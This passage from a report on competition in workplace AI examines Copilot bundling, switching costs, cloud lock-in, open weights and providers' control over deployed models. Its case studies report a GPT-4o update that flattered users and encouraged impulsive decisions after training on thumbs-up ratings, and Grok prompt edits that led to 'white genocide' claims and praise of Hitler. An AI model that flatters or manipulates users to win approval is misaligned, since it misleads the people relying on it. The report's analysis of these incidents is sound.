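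In the United States, a complainant would also have to show that Microsoft has power over the tying product. Many companies sell office software, but only Microsoft can sell Work IQ's view of a company's Microsoft 365 data. This resembles Kodak's hold over parts, and the argument runs into the same difficulty when customers renew. Microsoft announced Work IQ in late 2025, and the anonymous provider says Microsoft's large agreements typically run for at least three years. A company that signed in 2024 could not have known about the condition, but one that renews in 2027 will know about it. Microsoft would also argue that Graph is a substitute for Work IQ, and the court would have to compare the two in detail.

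The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Microsoft's home state, set out a test for bundle discounts like E7's in *Cascade Health v. PeaceHealth*, a 2008 ruling in a dispute between two Oregon hospital groups. The court subtracts the whole discount on the bundle from the price of the product that faces competition, then compares the result with the seller's cost of providing that product. For E7, subtracting the $18 discount from Copilot's $30 price leaves $12. The discount passes if Microsoft's average cost of serving a Copilot user is less than $12 a month. Only Microsoft knows that average. An employee who asks for two summaries a week surely costs far less than $12, while one who has agents working all day may cost more.

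### The bundle's reach and its actual use

The evidence on foreclosure is the most mixed. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats, while its commercial customers held more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats. After more than two years on sale, the paid assistant had reached about one in thirty users of the suite it runs in. Two months earlier OpenAI, which had no office suite, had reported 7 million seats for its workplace versions of ChatGPT, nearly half as many as Copilot. All these numbers have probably grown a good deal since.

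Seat counts also overstate use. The UK's Department for Business and Trade trialled 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024 and recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day. Copilot has improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's product, but it shows that people with a paid licence may use it little. Recon Analytics, a market research firm, found that the share of paying AI subscribers in America who used Copilot as their main tool fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Where workers could choose among Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, only about 8% preferred Copilot.

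Copilot lost ground even as its free placement in most business licences improved, so that placement was not enough to capture users. This is good evidence against the claim that the bundle has already shut out OpenAI or Google. It also supports Microsoft's statement that many customers use several assistants.

The evidence is a weaker guide to the future, since the European Commission's reasoning on Teams suggests that many customers may eventually settle on one assistant. The anonymous provider cites an Anthropic estimate that language models could in theory handle 90% of office and administrative tasks but are now used for less than 40%. If that is roughly right, organisations have yet to choose a provider for most of this work, and those choices will tend to involve agents with extensive access to company data. Staff who like ChatGPT for drafting may have no say in which company's agent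 their employer connects to the payroll system.

E7 will also make Copilot's sales figures harder to interpret. Every E7 licence includes a Copilot seat, whether or not the customer wants one, so the number of paid seats can rise without any change in customers' preferences. Microsoft's figures also include employees who use Claude inside Copilot, even though Anthropic's model writes the answers. Anthropic keeps some of the revenue from those customers but loses the relationship with them.

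A better test would compare how often similar organisations using Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace buy an assistant from a third company. The comparison would have to allow for the AI that Google also includes in its suite. The case for foreclosure would be strong if Microsoft's customers bought outside assistants much less often than others of the same size and sector, and if those who had recently received Copilot Chat bought fewer afterwards. The CMA has the power to demand this data.

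### The American investigation and the consumer cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent several of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about Microsoft's licensing terms and how it bundles AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. Such demands work much like subpoenas, and the agency uses them to gather evidence before deciding whether to accuse anyone. At that stage the FTC had not publicly accused Microsoft of anything, and it could still close the investigation without suing. If it did sue over a tie involving platform software, the rule of reason would probably apply.

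From January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans, Personal and Family, and raised their prices. It kept a cheaper plan without Copilot, called Classic, but regulators allege that customers had trouble finding out about it. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025 on behalf of about 2.7 million subscribers. It said the annual price of a Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159, and that people saw the Classic plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Italy's authority has taken up the same subject. In Britain the CMA opened a case on 29 July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026). Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) describes the same complaint about Classic.

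These disputes are about disclosure. They depend on the claim that customers could have refused Copilot if Microsoft had clearly told them so, whereas a tying complaint would rest on customers being unable to refuse it. Microsoft could have kept the same plans and prices if it had shown the two prices side by side in an email. The CMA's business software case does not cover household subscriptions.

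### What British rules could change

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes funding from technology companies, also objects to special rules. Its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that the CMA defines business software too broadly, that Microsoft should not be designated, and that ordinary competition law is the better way to deal with any real problem. The last point has some force. In an ordinary case, an authority must prove that particular conduct harmed competition, which protects useful integration from a regulator's guesswork. The CMA, by contrast, can impose a conduct requirement on a designated firm without evidence of past or present harm.

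The argument against waiting for an ordinary competition case is that it takes too long, as Slack found over Teams. Microsoft has chosen to apply its promises in that case worldwide, but the CMA notes that nobody can enforce them in the UK. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which also sets rules in advance, covers Windows but not Microsoft 365. The CMA says it may accept voluntary promises, a middle option between an ordinary case and a strict rule, where they would help customers sooner. The anonymous provider wants binding rules from the start.

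Under the 2024 Act, the CMA could address most of the complaints about Copilot directly. It can bar a designated firm from requiring or encouraging customers to use its other products alongside the designated ones, which could cover both the condition on Work IQ and the discount in E7. It can also bar the firm from favouring its own products or restricting interoperability. A firm can defend conduct that breaks a rule by showing that the benefits to users outweigh the harm, so Microsoft's arguments about security and lower prices would still matter.

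The Act also goes further than tying law in addressing control. The CMA may require a designated firm to explain changes that are likely to have a material effect on users, and to give reasonable notice of them. Applied to Copilot, such a rule could require Microsoft to warn a council before changing how the assistant summarises meetings, even if no competitor lost a sale. The council would have time to test the new version and object, but the rule alone would not give it the right to keep the old one.

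## How hard it is to leave a provider

A council that gets notice of an unwelcome change to its AI assistant can object, but the provider has a commercial reason to listen only if the council could switch to another provider. The argument's third premise is that it often can't, because customers who adopt a software owner's AI then find it hard to leave. Economists have a well-developed theory of switching costs, and there is good evidence on how often customers change cloud and model providers. The evidence is much thinner for AI agents, which may be the hardest to leave.

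### Bargains first, higher prices later

Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford, worked out much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s and 1990s. He listed several of their sources, and each has a counterpart in office AI. A new assistant may not work with the software a company already has. Ending one contract and starting another takes time. Staff have to learn the new product, and nobody knows beforehand how well it will do the job. Sellers also add switching costs, for example by offering discounts that customers lose if they buy elsewhere.

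Training staff to use a new provider's system takes up working time. The exit fees and lost discounts that sellers add only transfer money from the customer to the seller, so a regulator can abolish an exit fee without making more work for anybody.

Suppose an assistant costs £100 a year to supply, and switching to a rival costs the customer £50. In the second year the seller can charge £150, because a customer who left would pay the rival £100 plus the £50 switching cost. Sellers know this in advance, so they compete for new customers by charging as little as £50 in the first year. The higher price in the second year then only makes up for the discount in the first, and the customer pays £200 over the two years, which is what the service costs to supply.

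In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Klemperer concluded that competition for new customers can sometimes make up for the lack of competition once those customers are locked in, but that switching costs more often soften competition and favour sellers that already have many customers.

The initial deal also does little to protect a buyer against later changes in what the product does. A buyer comparing two prices can guess that the lower one will rise, but it can't predict how an assistant will summarise meetings in three years, because the seller doesn't know either. So competition may compensate customers for later price rises but not for later changes in the assistant's behaviour.

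Customers who can't leave a provider get some protection from those who haven't yet chosen one, because a seller that makes its assistant worse for everybody loses new buyers. Microsoft still has a lot to gain from growth, since few of its business users had the paid Copilot in January 2026. This protection will weaken once most organisations have chosen an assistant, because there will be fewer new buyers to lose.

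### What £200 a head buys the provider

Suppose an organisation of 10,000 people wants to replace its AI assistant. Training takes each person half a day, which costs £100 in wages. Connecting the new assistant to the organisation's files, setting its permissions and testing it costs £1 million, or another £100 per person. Moving therefore costs £200 per person, or £2 million in all. If the organisation expects to use the new assistant for three years, it will tolerate unwelcome changes that cost it up to about £67 per person a year before it leaves.

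The figures are invented, but they show what the threshold depends on. An organisation that looks one year ahead will tolerate £200 a year, and one that looks five years ahead will tolerate £40. AI products change so quickly that a manager may not count on keeping one for long, which makes staying more attractive. A rival can lower the threshold by paying part of the cost of moving, and £100 per person would cut it to £33. Small organisations have fewer people over whom to spread the cost of the technical work. If an organisation of 1,000 people needed £300,000 of it, moving would cost £400 per person, and the threshold would be £133.

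The threshold is also an average over the whole organisation. Suppose a new model handles Welsh badly, and 500 of the 10,000 staff work mostly in Welsh. If the change costs each of them £1,000 a year in lost time, the organisation loses £1.5 million over three years. That is less than the £2 million cost of leaving, so it stays, although those 500 staff now have a much worse tool.

Using two products side by side, or multi-homing, makes a provider easier to leave because the customer has already paid part of the cost of moving. Suppose the organisation gives 1,000 people a second assistant at £240 each a year. Because that assistant is connected and tested, and 1,000 people know how to use it, moving the other 9,000 would cost only £900,000, and the threshold falls from £67 to £30. But the second assistant costs £720,000 over three years and saves £1.1 million only if the organisation moves.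 As insurance alone, it is worth buying only if the chance of moving is above about 65%. An organisation will usually keep two assistants only if some staff find the second one useful, or if it expects its main provider to treat it better when it has a visible alternative.

### Cloud customers rarely move

The best measurements come from cloud computing. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Cloud services market study final report* that providers compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time. The theory predicts this when customers are hard to win back later.

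The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Large customers often use more than one cloud but still spend most of their money with one main provider.

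A low switching rate does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. The CMA's case is stronger because many customers told it that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits, and because providers' high returns lasted. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

The CMA also examined egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. It couldn't judge their effect from what customers had paid, because a fee high enough to stop people leaving brings in very little money. In its *Appendix M*, it instead calculated what it would cost UK customers of Microsoft, AWS and Google, at list prices, to move all the data they actually stored out once. Spread over a typical three-year contract, the average yearly cost was between 0 and 5% of a customer's annual spending.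 At least nine in ten customers were in that range, though the cost would be proportionally higher for the smallest ones. The CMA published only ranges, to protect confidential data.

Microsoft replied that customers often negotiate discounts, and both companies pointed out that they already waived the fees for customers who left altogether. The CMA answered that its method also understated the burden in some ways. For example, a customer halfway through a move may have to transfer the same data more than once. Customers' opinions aren't conclusive either, since the CMA noted in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that those who have never thought about leaving are less likely to know what it would cost.

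A fee of this size would stop few customers who badly wanted to leave. The bigger obstacles are probably technical. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a company that switches has to rebuild its applications, and its engineers' skills don't fully transfer.

In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who move even one service to a rival, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* says Microsoft's earlier waiver had not covered customers leaving single services. The commitments are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* notes. These changes will help test whether egress fees have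 been the main barrier to switching. If so, the switching rate should rise noticeably over the next few years.

The early signs are modest. On 15 October 2026 Amazon updated *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026), its account of the changes, which credits the spread of AI services with giving customers "unprecedented freedom to choose". The next day the CMA said the two companies could do more. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), in November it began asking developers how they use identity and access management, the software that decides who may do what in a cloud. Identity and access management matters more for AI than egress fees do, because an agent needs permissions to do anything useful.

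### Leaving an office suite

There is no public switching rate for office suites to compare with the 1% for cloud. The CMA has commissioned Jigsaw's interviews partly to learn whether Microsoft's customers could switch, and Microsoft expects the evidence to show that customers differ a great deal. Until the findings are available, the most useful evidence comes from public bodies that have tried to switch.

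The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is moving about 30,000 staff from Microsoft's office software to open-source programs. In December 2025 its digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees during 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million that year. The spending comes to about €300 per member of staff, which suggests that £200 is a plausible guess for moving an assistant. But the €9 million covers only one year of a longer project and leaves out the hours staff lose while learning the new software. The state had by then converted nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration. Many of the remaining workplaces depended on specialist programs that need Word or Excel.

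A move can also fail. The city of Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux and open-source office programs, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows after complaints about compatibility. A customer deciding whether to leave has to allow for the chance of paying for both the move and the return.

Public bodies may also face legal limits on switching. The CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement* records a claim by Oracle that government agencies may not be allowed to take a short-term loss on a move that would save money later. Oracle is a cloud provider that competes with Microsoft and AWS, and it wants those agencies as customers. If the claim is right, an agency under such a rule could leave its provider only if the first year's savings covered the whole cost of moving, even if the move would save money over three years.

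Switching costs also help explain why an overcharge can last. Adshead reported in June that the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. The group has an interest in a high figure, but even this one is only about 3% of the £1.9 billion that public bodies reportedly spent on Microsoft licences in 2024–25. On a licence that costs £500 a year, it comes to about £16. A council facing the switching costs in the example would not leave until it was losing £67 per person, so it would pay the £16.

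### Models are easier to change

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Its customers can often switch models by editing one name in their code. Researchers use its records to study how customers behave when switching is technically easy.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It found that the leading models and developers changed often, and that no model was best for every use. The share of firms using several models rose over time, but most firms still did most of their work with one. The economists interpret the rise as experimentation rather than a lasting habit, much as the European Commission viewed companies' use of Slack alongside Teams.

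The same researchers found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence, but their share of tokens, the small units of text that models process, stayed below 30%. Benchmarks may miss qualities that customers care about, such as reliability or speed. Customers may also have built and tested their products around one model and see no reason to repeat that work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, lists migration cost and earlier testing among the factors that affect demand. It found that QwQ-32B had many hosts but little traffic, though it did not measure how much of this was due to migration cost.

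In a 2026 successor paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found that leading models often lose their places. They also estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

Researchers disagree on how strongly customers respond to price. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated an increase of slightly more than 10%, though they call that estimate preliminary. The OpenRouter result is weak evidence that customers are locked in, because the study compared different models at different prices, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student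 thesis covering six months of weekly data, found that the listed price of an individual model barely moves, so there are few price changes from which to learn how customers react.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1%. Developers who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models probably want to keep their options open, so companies that signed a contract with one model developer may change models less often.

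Many individual subscribers would stay with their chatbot provider after a price rise, even though they have no connectors or administrators to worry about. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 69 paying ChatGPT users about what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which is $60 a year on a $20 monthly plan. 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade and the rest would give up AI tools. The sample is small, the question was hypothetical, and some of those who would stay presumably just like ChatGPT.

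Changing a model inside an organisation's own software takes more work than changing one on OpenRouter, but still fairly little. Suppose the organisation of 10,000 people has built 40 automated tasks on a model. Rewriting the prompts takes two days per task at £400 a day, or £32,000. Staff then check 200 outputs from each task at three minutes apiece, which takes 400 hours and costs £16,000 at £40 an hour. The total is £48,000, or about £5 per person, compared with £200 for replacing the assistant. Even if this estimate is five times too low, replacing the model costs only about an eighth as much as replacing the assistant. The gap would be smaller in a hospital, where a change of model may require a clinical safety review.

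### What an agent accumulates

A customer who switches to another AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks in other programs, would have to rebuild what the old one had accumulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, counts chat history, credentials and the work of setting up MCP connections among the costs of switching.

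| What the customer has built up | What it can take along | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of people, projects and preferences | Text that users can see and copy | Links between people and documents that the old provider worked out |
| Connections to other software | Connectors built to a shared standard | Signing in to each system, and replacing private connectors |
| Permissions | The written policy | Granting each right in the new system, then checking the result |
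| Prompts and tests | Both, as text files | Prompts that the new model follows differently |
| Staff habits | General skill in using AI | Knowledge of where this particular agent goes wrong |

One person can easily move an assistant's memory by asking it to write out what it remembers and pasting the answer into another assistant. This is much harder for an organisation whose agents have spent several years learning who approves what. Some of that knowledge may exist only as an index or a set of scores inside the provider's software, which another company's agent could not use.

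Permissions are probably the most expensive item, because a mistake is dangerous and hard to spot. A company can test a new model by reading a sample of its answers. To test permissions, it has to establish that the agent can't open the salary file or pay an invoice above its limit, and a sample of successful tasks is weak evidence of that. Microsoft's tests of rival assistants in SharePoint found failures of this kind, even between products meant to follow the same rules.

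Staff habits also matter for safety. People who have learned that an agent misreads dates on scanned invoices will check the dates. After a switch to a new agent, they may keep checking the dates and miss its mistakes with currencies.

Some of these costs are falling. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to change clouds "at least to a degree", and they should also reduce the work of moving connectors and prompts. Assistants also resemble one another more than older office programs did, because people use them by typing ordinary sentences. If coding agents halved the technical cost in the example, moving would cost £150 per person and the threshold would fall to £50 a year.

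Reliable measurements of what it costs to move an agent are hard to find, and most figures come from surveys by firms that sell migration tools or rival products. Moving seems to be slow for large customers. Even the Pentagon allowed itself months when it tried to drop Anthropic in 2026. There is good evidence that the model is easy to swap. The claim that the layer holding data and permissions is hard to swap rests on the behaviour of cloud customers, a few public-sector migrations and the nature of the work. These make the claim likely, but they are not enough to tell whether the cost is £50 or £500 per person.

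### Open weights as a way out

An organisation that dislikes what its provider does to a model can download an open-weight one and run it itself. How useful this is depends on the quality of open models, which have come close to the best closed ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. This placed it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Taboga, it came second to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects involving spreadsheets and presentations. Developers on both sides have released newer models since, so the gap keeps changing, but it hardly matters for tasks like summarising a meeting.

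Running the whole index with Kimi K3 cost $2,437, only about 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 produced text at less than half the speed. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so an organisation would need eight specialised chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A council is unlikely to buy such a machine, and smaller open models would serve it better. It could also pay a company to host Kimi K3. It would then have a provider again, but one it could easily replace, since several companies can host the same weights.

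Capacity can be a problem too. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after the release because it could not meet demand. An organisation that leaves its provider in an emergency may not find a host with room for 10,000 new users that week.

Share prices give a rough idea of which companies open-weight models threaten. Taboga compared prices over the three days around Kimi K3's release. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that mostly sell models, lost 35% and 17% of their value, while Microsoft lost 0.5%. Taboga treats these figures as descriptive because company results, a wider fall in chip stocks and the US–Iran war also affected prices in those days. Still, they suggest that investors saw a strong open model as a danger to firms that mostly sell models, and as hardly any danger to Microsoft, which owns an office suite.

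An open model helps an organisation most with software it has built itself. It is much less useful as a replacement for an office suite's assistant because it would still need access to the suite's meeting transcripts and files.

### What would make leaving easier

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services, including software sold as an online service, even if the provider is not dominant. Customers need to give no more than two months' notice to leave. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that a faster move is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, IBM already charges departing EU customers only what the transfer costs and plans to charge nothing once the ban begins. It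 does not offer the at-cost rate in the UK.

The Act gives less help to customers who want to use two providers at once, because a provider may still charge them the cost of moving data between the services. This is a weakness, because using two providers lets a customer prepare to leave one without having decided to.

It is also unclear how much of an agent the Act requires providers to hand over. They must hand over the data that customers put in and the data that customers' use generates, but not the provider's own intellectual property or trade secrets. Emails and chat logs clearly belong to the customer. An agent's record of which manager usually approves which kind of contract comes from both the customer's data and the provider's methods, so lawyers could argue for or against handing it over.

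There is good evidence that portability can work when what is being moved is simple. In 1993 American regulators let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies. The economist Brian Viard later found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response. But permissions written for one provider's agent, unlike telephone numbers, do not work the same way with every provider.

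Shared standards are supposed to provide some of that sameness. Without one, a company that wants to try five assistants with twenty internal systems could need a hundred separate connectors. With the Model Context Protocol, each assistant and each system needs to support the standard only once, for a total of twenty-five implementations. This saves the most work for customers that use several assistants, so the protocol makes multi-homing easier as well as switching. But it covers only the connection, not the memory, permissions or tests. The owner of a system can also support the protocol and still decide who may use the system, as the condition on Work IQ shows.

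Making it easier for customers to leave also has drawbacks. In the two-year example, a seller that can no longer charge £150 in the second year has no reason to charge £50 in the first, so introductory discounts would shrink. This would hurt small organisations that adopt AI only because it comes cheaply with something else. Exporting memory creates another copy of sensitive information that somebody could steal.

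A customer can make leaving easier without waiting for a regulator by keeping its prompts, its tests and a plain list of what each agent may do in its own files, outside the provider's product. This takes little work in the first month, but reconstructing the same material three years later takes a great deal. Even if such preparation removed all the technical costs in the example, the 10,000 people would still need their half day of training. At £100 each, that is enough to make the organisation accept unwelcome changes worth £33 per person a year rather than leave.

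## What a provider can change in AI already in use

An organisation that will tolerate unwelcome changes that cost it £33 or £67 per person a year has a problem only if its provider can impose them. The argument's fourth premise is that providers can do this without their customers' consent. Software firms change their products constantly, and most customers welcome it, so the premise needs a test that separates ordinary updates from control.

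A provider has downstream control over a customer if it can make a change alone, the customer can neither refuse nor postpone the change, and the customer can't easily leave. The second condition is a matter of degree, because a customer that can postpone a change for long enough can leave before it takes effect. If replacing a model takes six weeks, six months' notice protects the customer about as well as a veto would. Fifteen days' notice protects a customer much less if its assistant would take a year to replace.

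Market share determines how many organisations a change reaches, not whether the provider has control. A record system used by 3% of hospitals may pass all three tests with every one of them, while a developer whose models answer 40% of all requests may fail the second and third with customers who keep fixed versions and have a rival's model tested and ready. Microsoft had influence but not control when it made Copilot run in meetings without saving a transcript, because any administrator could set the policy back, though for an administrator who never read the notice the result was the same as if Microsoft had control.

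### Eight levers

A provider can retrain or replace the model's weights, which can shift behaviour across every task at once in ways the provider may not predict. The provider can also leave the model unchanged and edit the system prompt, which takes minutes. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an application sends with each request.

Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, and block or redirect some of them. In late September 2025, for example, OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Tools and permissions determine what an assistant can open and do. Slack's limits on message access in 2025 changed what other companies' AI could answer, even though no one had changed the AI itself. Default settings matter because few people change them.

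Usage terms limit what customers may do with the AI, and were the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Terms can also restrict who may be a customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by organisations in countries it does not serve, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere.

Finally, a provider can end the service, either by retiring a model for everybody or by refusing to serve one customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the capacity it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. A month later Microsoft cut off the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days.

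| Lever | Built into a suite | Through an API, with a pinned version | In-house, from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider, though the customer can bar some suppliers | Provider, but fixed until retirement | Customer |
| System prompt | Provider, though the customer can often add instructions | Mostly the customer | Customer |
| Filters | Provider, with some settings for administrators | Provider, with some settings for developers | Customer |
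| Tools and permissions | Provider chooses the tools, customer the data | Customer | Customer |
| Default settings | Provider | Provider, but the customer can override them in each request | Customer |
| Usage terms | Provider | Provider | The developer's licence, as it stood at download |
| Retirement | Provider | Provider, after notice | Customer |
| Refusal of service | Provider | Provider | Nobody for the model, though a host or hardware supplier can refuse |

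Version pinning takes the first lever away from the provider for a while, and buying through an API gives the customer most of the next few. Buying through an API does not limit the provider's control over terms or refusal. Open weights give the customer nearly all the control, which is also their main drawback. The Marketing AI Institute quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, pointing out that a developer can't roll back a bad open model, since copies of it stay in use.

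### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT a new version of the model. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

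OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and several reward signals score them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked good alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

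OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it released the update.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew there was a problem with its GPT-4o update. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So most users had the bad version for three or four days. Nobody outside OpenAI could have postponed the update, and few knew it had happened, because the company had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name.

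The case easily meets the first two tests but is much weaker on the third, because a person who disliked the new ChatGPT could open a rival's chatbot in a minute. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even subtle updates.

### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. In February, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

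In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. xAI reversed the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), it said that someone had circumvented its code review for prompts, and it promised further checks. It also published Grok's prompts on GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

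Those measures were meant to stop an employee acting alone. In July xAI itself added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon posted praise of Hitler. xAI later apologised and blamed old instructions that a code update had brought back into use for sixteen hours. The prompts were public by then, so reporters could see the new line and watch xAI delete it. ChatGPT's users could not do the same in April.

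The prompt is part of the application, so these edits affected Grok on X but would not have affected a company that sent requests to an xAI model with its own prompt. Microsoft offers xAI's models to American customers inside Copilot, where Microsoft controls the prompt and is responsible for preventing a night-time edit to it.

### The end of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had built habits around GPT-4o or grown fond of its manner, and they protested. OpenAI brought it back within days for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told them they would get ample notice if the company ever retired it, according to Nairametrics (2026).

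On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had made its newer models warmer and more creative in response to user protest (OpenAI, 2026). On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. It also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because the total includes everyone on the free plan, who could not. Still, serving an old model requires keeping computers running for it, and 0.1% of users is a small group to do that for.

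OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep the model a little longer, until 3 April 2026, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs. Any GPT still on a retired model then moved automatically to the nearest newer one. This was convenient, but a custom GPT that somebody had tested on GPT-4o in 2025 could then be answering staff using a model it had not been tested on.

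### Who picks the model inside Copilot

According to *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post by a Microsoft employee (tannerbriggs, 2025), Microsoft regularly upgrades Copilot's models and customers need to do nothing. Microsoft advises them against doing a new risk assessment because security, privacy and data handling stay the same, though it will supply documents to customers whose own rules require one.

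The argument is sound for security but doesn't cover behaviour. A new model can respect every file permission and still summarise a disciplinary hearing differently. According to the post, customers should expect better reasoning and more fluent answers, which are changes in behaviour, though welcome ones.

tannerbriggs also assured customers that OpenAI received none of their data and was not a subprocessor, a position "consistent across all model transitions". Eleven months later Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor. It did give notice and an off switch, and the earlier post carried a disclaimer that it was no contractual commitment. A customer that had copied the assurance into its privacy assessment would still have had to notice, and rewrite it. Customers that used the off switch could also lose some Copilot features, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as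 a subprocessor* (2026).

Claude's route into Copilot was similar. Customers at first opted in under Anthropic's own commercial terms. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft replaced that arrangement with one under its own contract and turned Claude on for most commercial customers, but left it off in the UK, the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries. Customers still relying on the old terms lost Claude on 1 May unless they accepted the new ones. From late April administrators could allow an outside developer's models for chosen staff only, a real gain in control. Microsoft will turn Claude on by default for EU and EFTA customers on 9 December, eleven months after the January change, according to Runbook Lab's *Claude in Copilot on by default 9 December*. Constantin reported the same date for UK organisations.

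The clearest test of 2026 came when Microsoft brought its own models into Excel and Outlook. *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook*, an article from Office Watch, a long-running newsletter for Office users, gives more detail from the Bloomberg report that Stan covered. Microsoft's in-house MAI models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week in place of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The button looked the same and Microsoft made no announcement. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had explained the motive in June, saying of payments to Anthropic that "our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost".

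Even 100,000 prompts a week, a figure from a single anonymous source, is only one for every 150 of the 15 million paid Copilot seats in January. Microsoft declined to comment. The case still matters because administrators appear to have less control over Microsoft's own models. A company can block Anthropic and the models that OpenAI runs, but Office Watch found no setting to block MAI. A customer that turns off outside suppliers to avoid unexpected changes therefore becomes more dependent on the models Microsoft swaps most freely.

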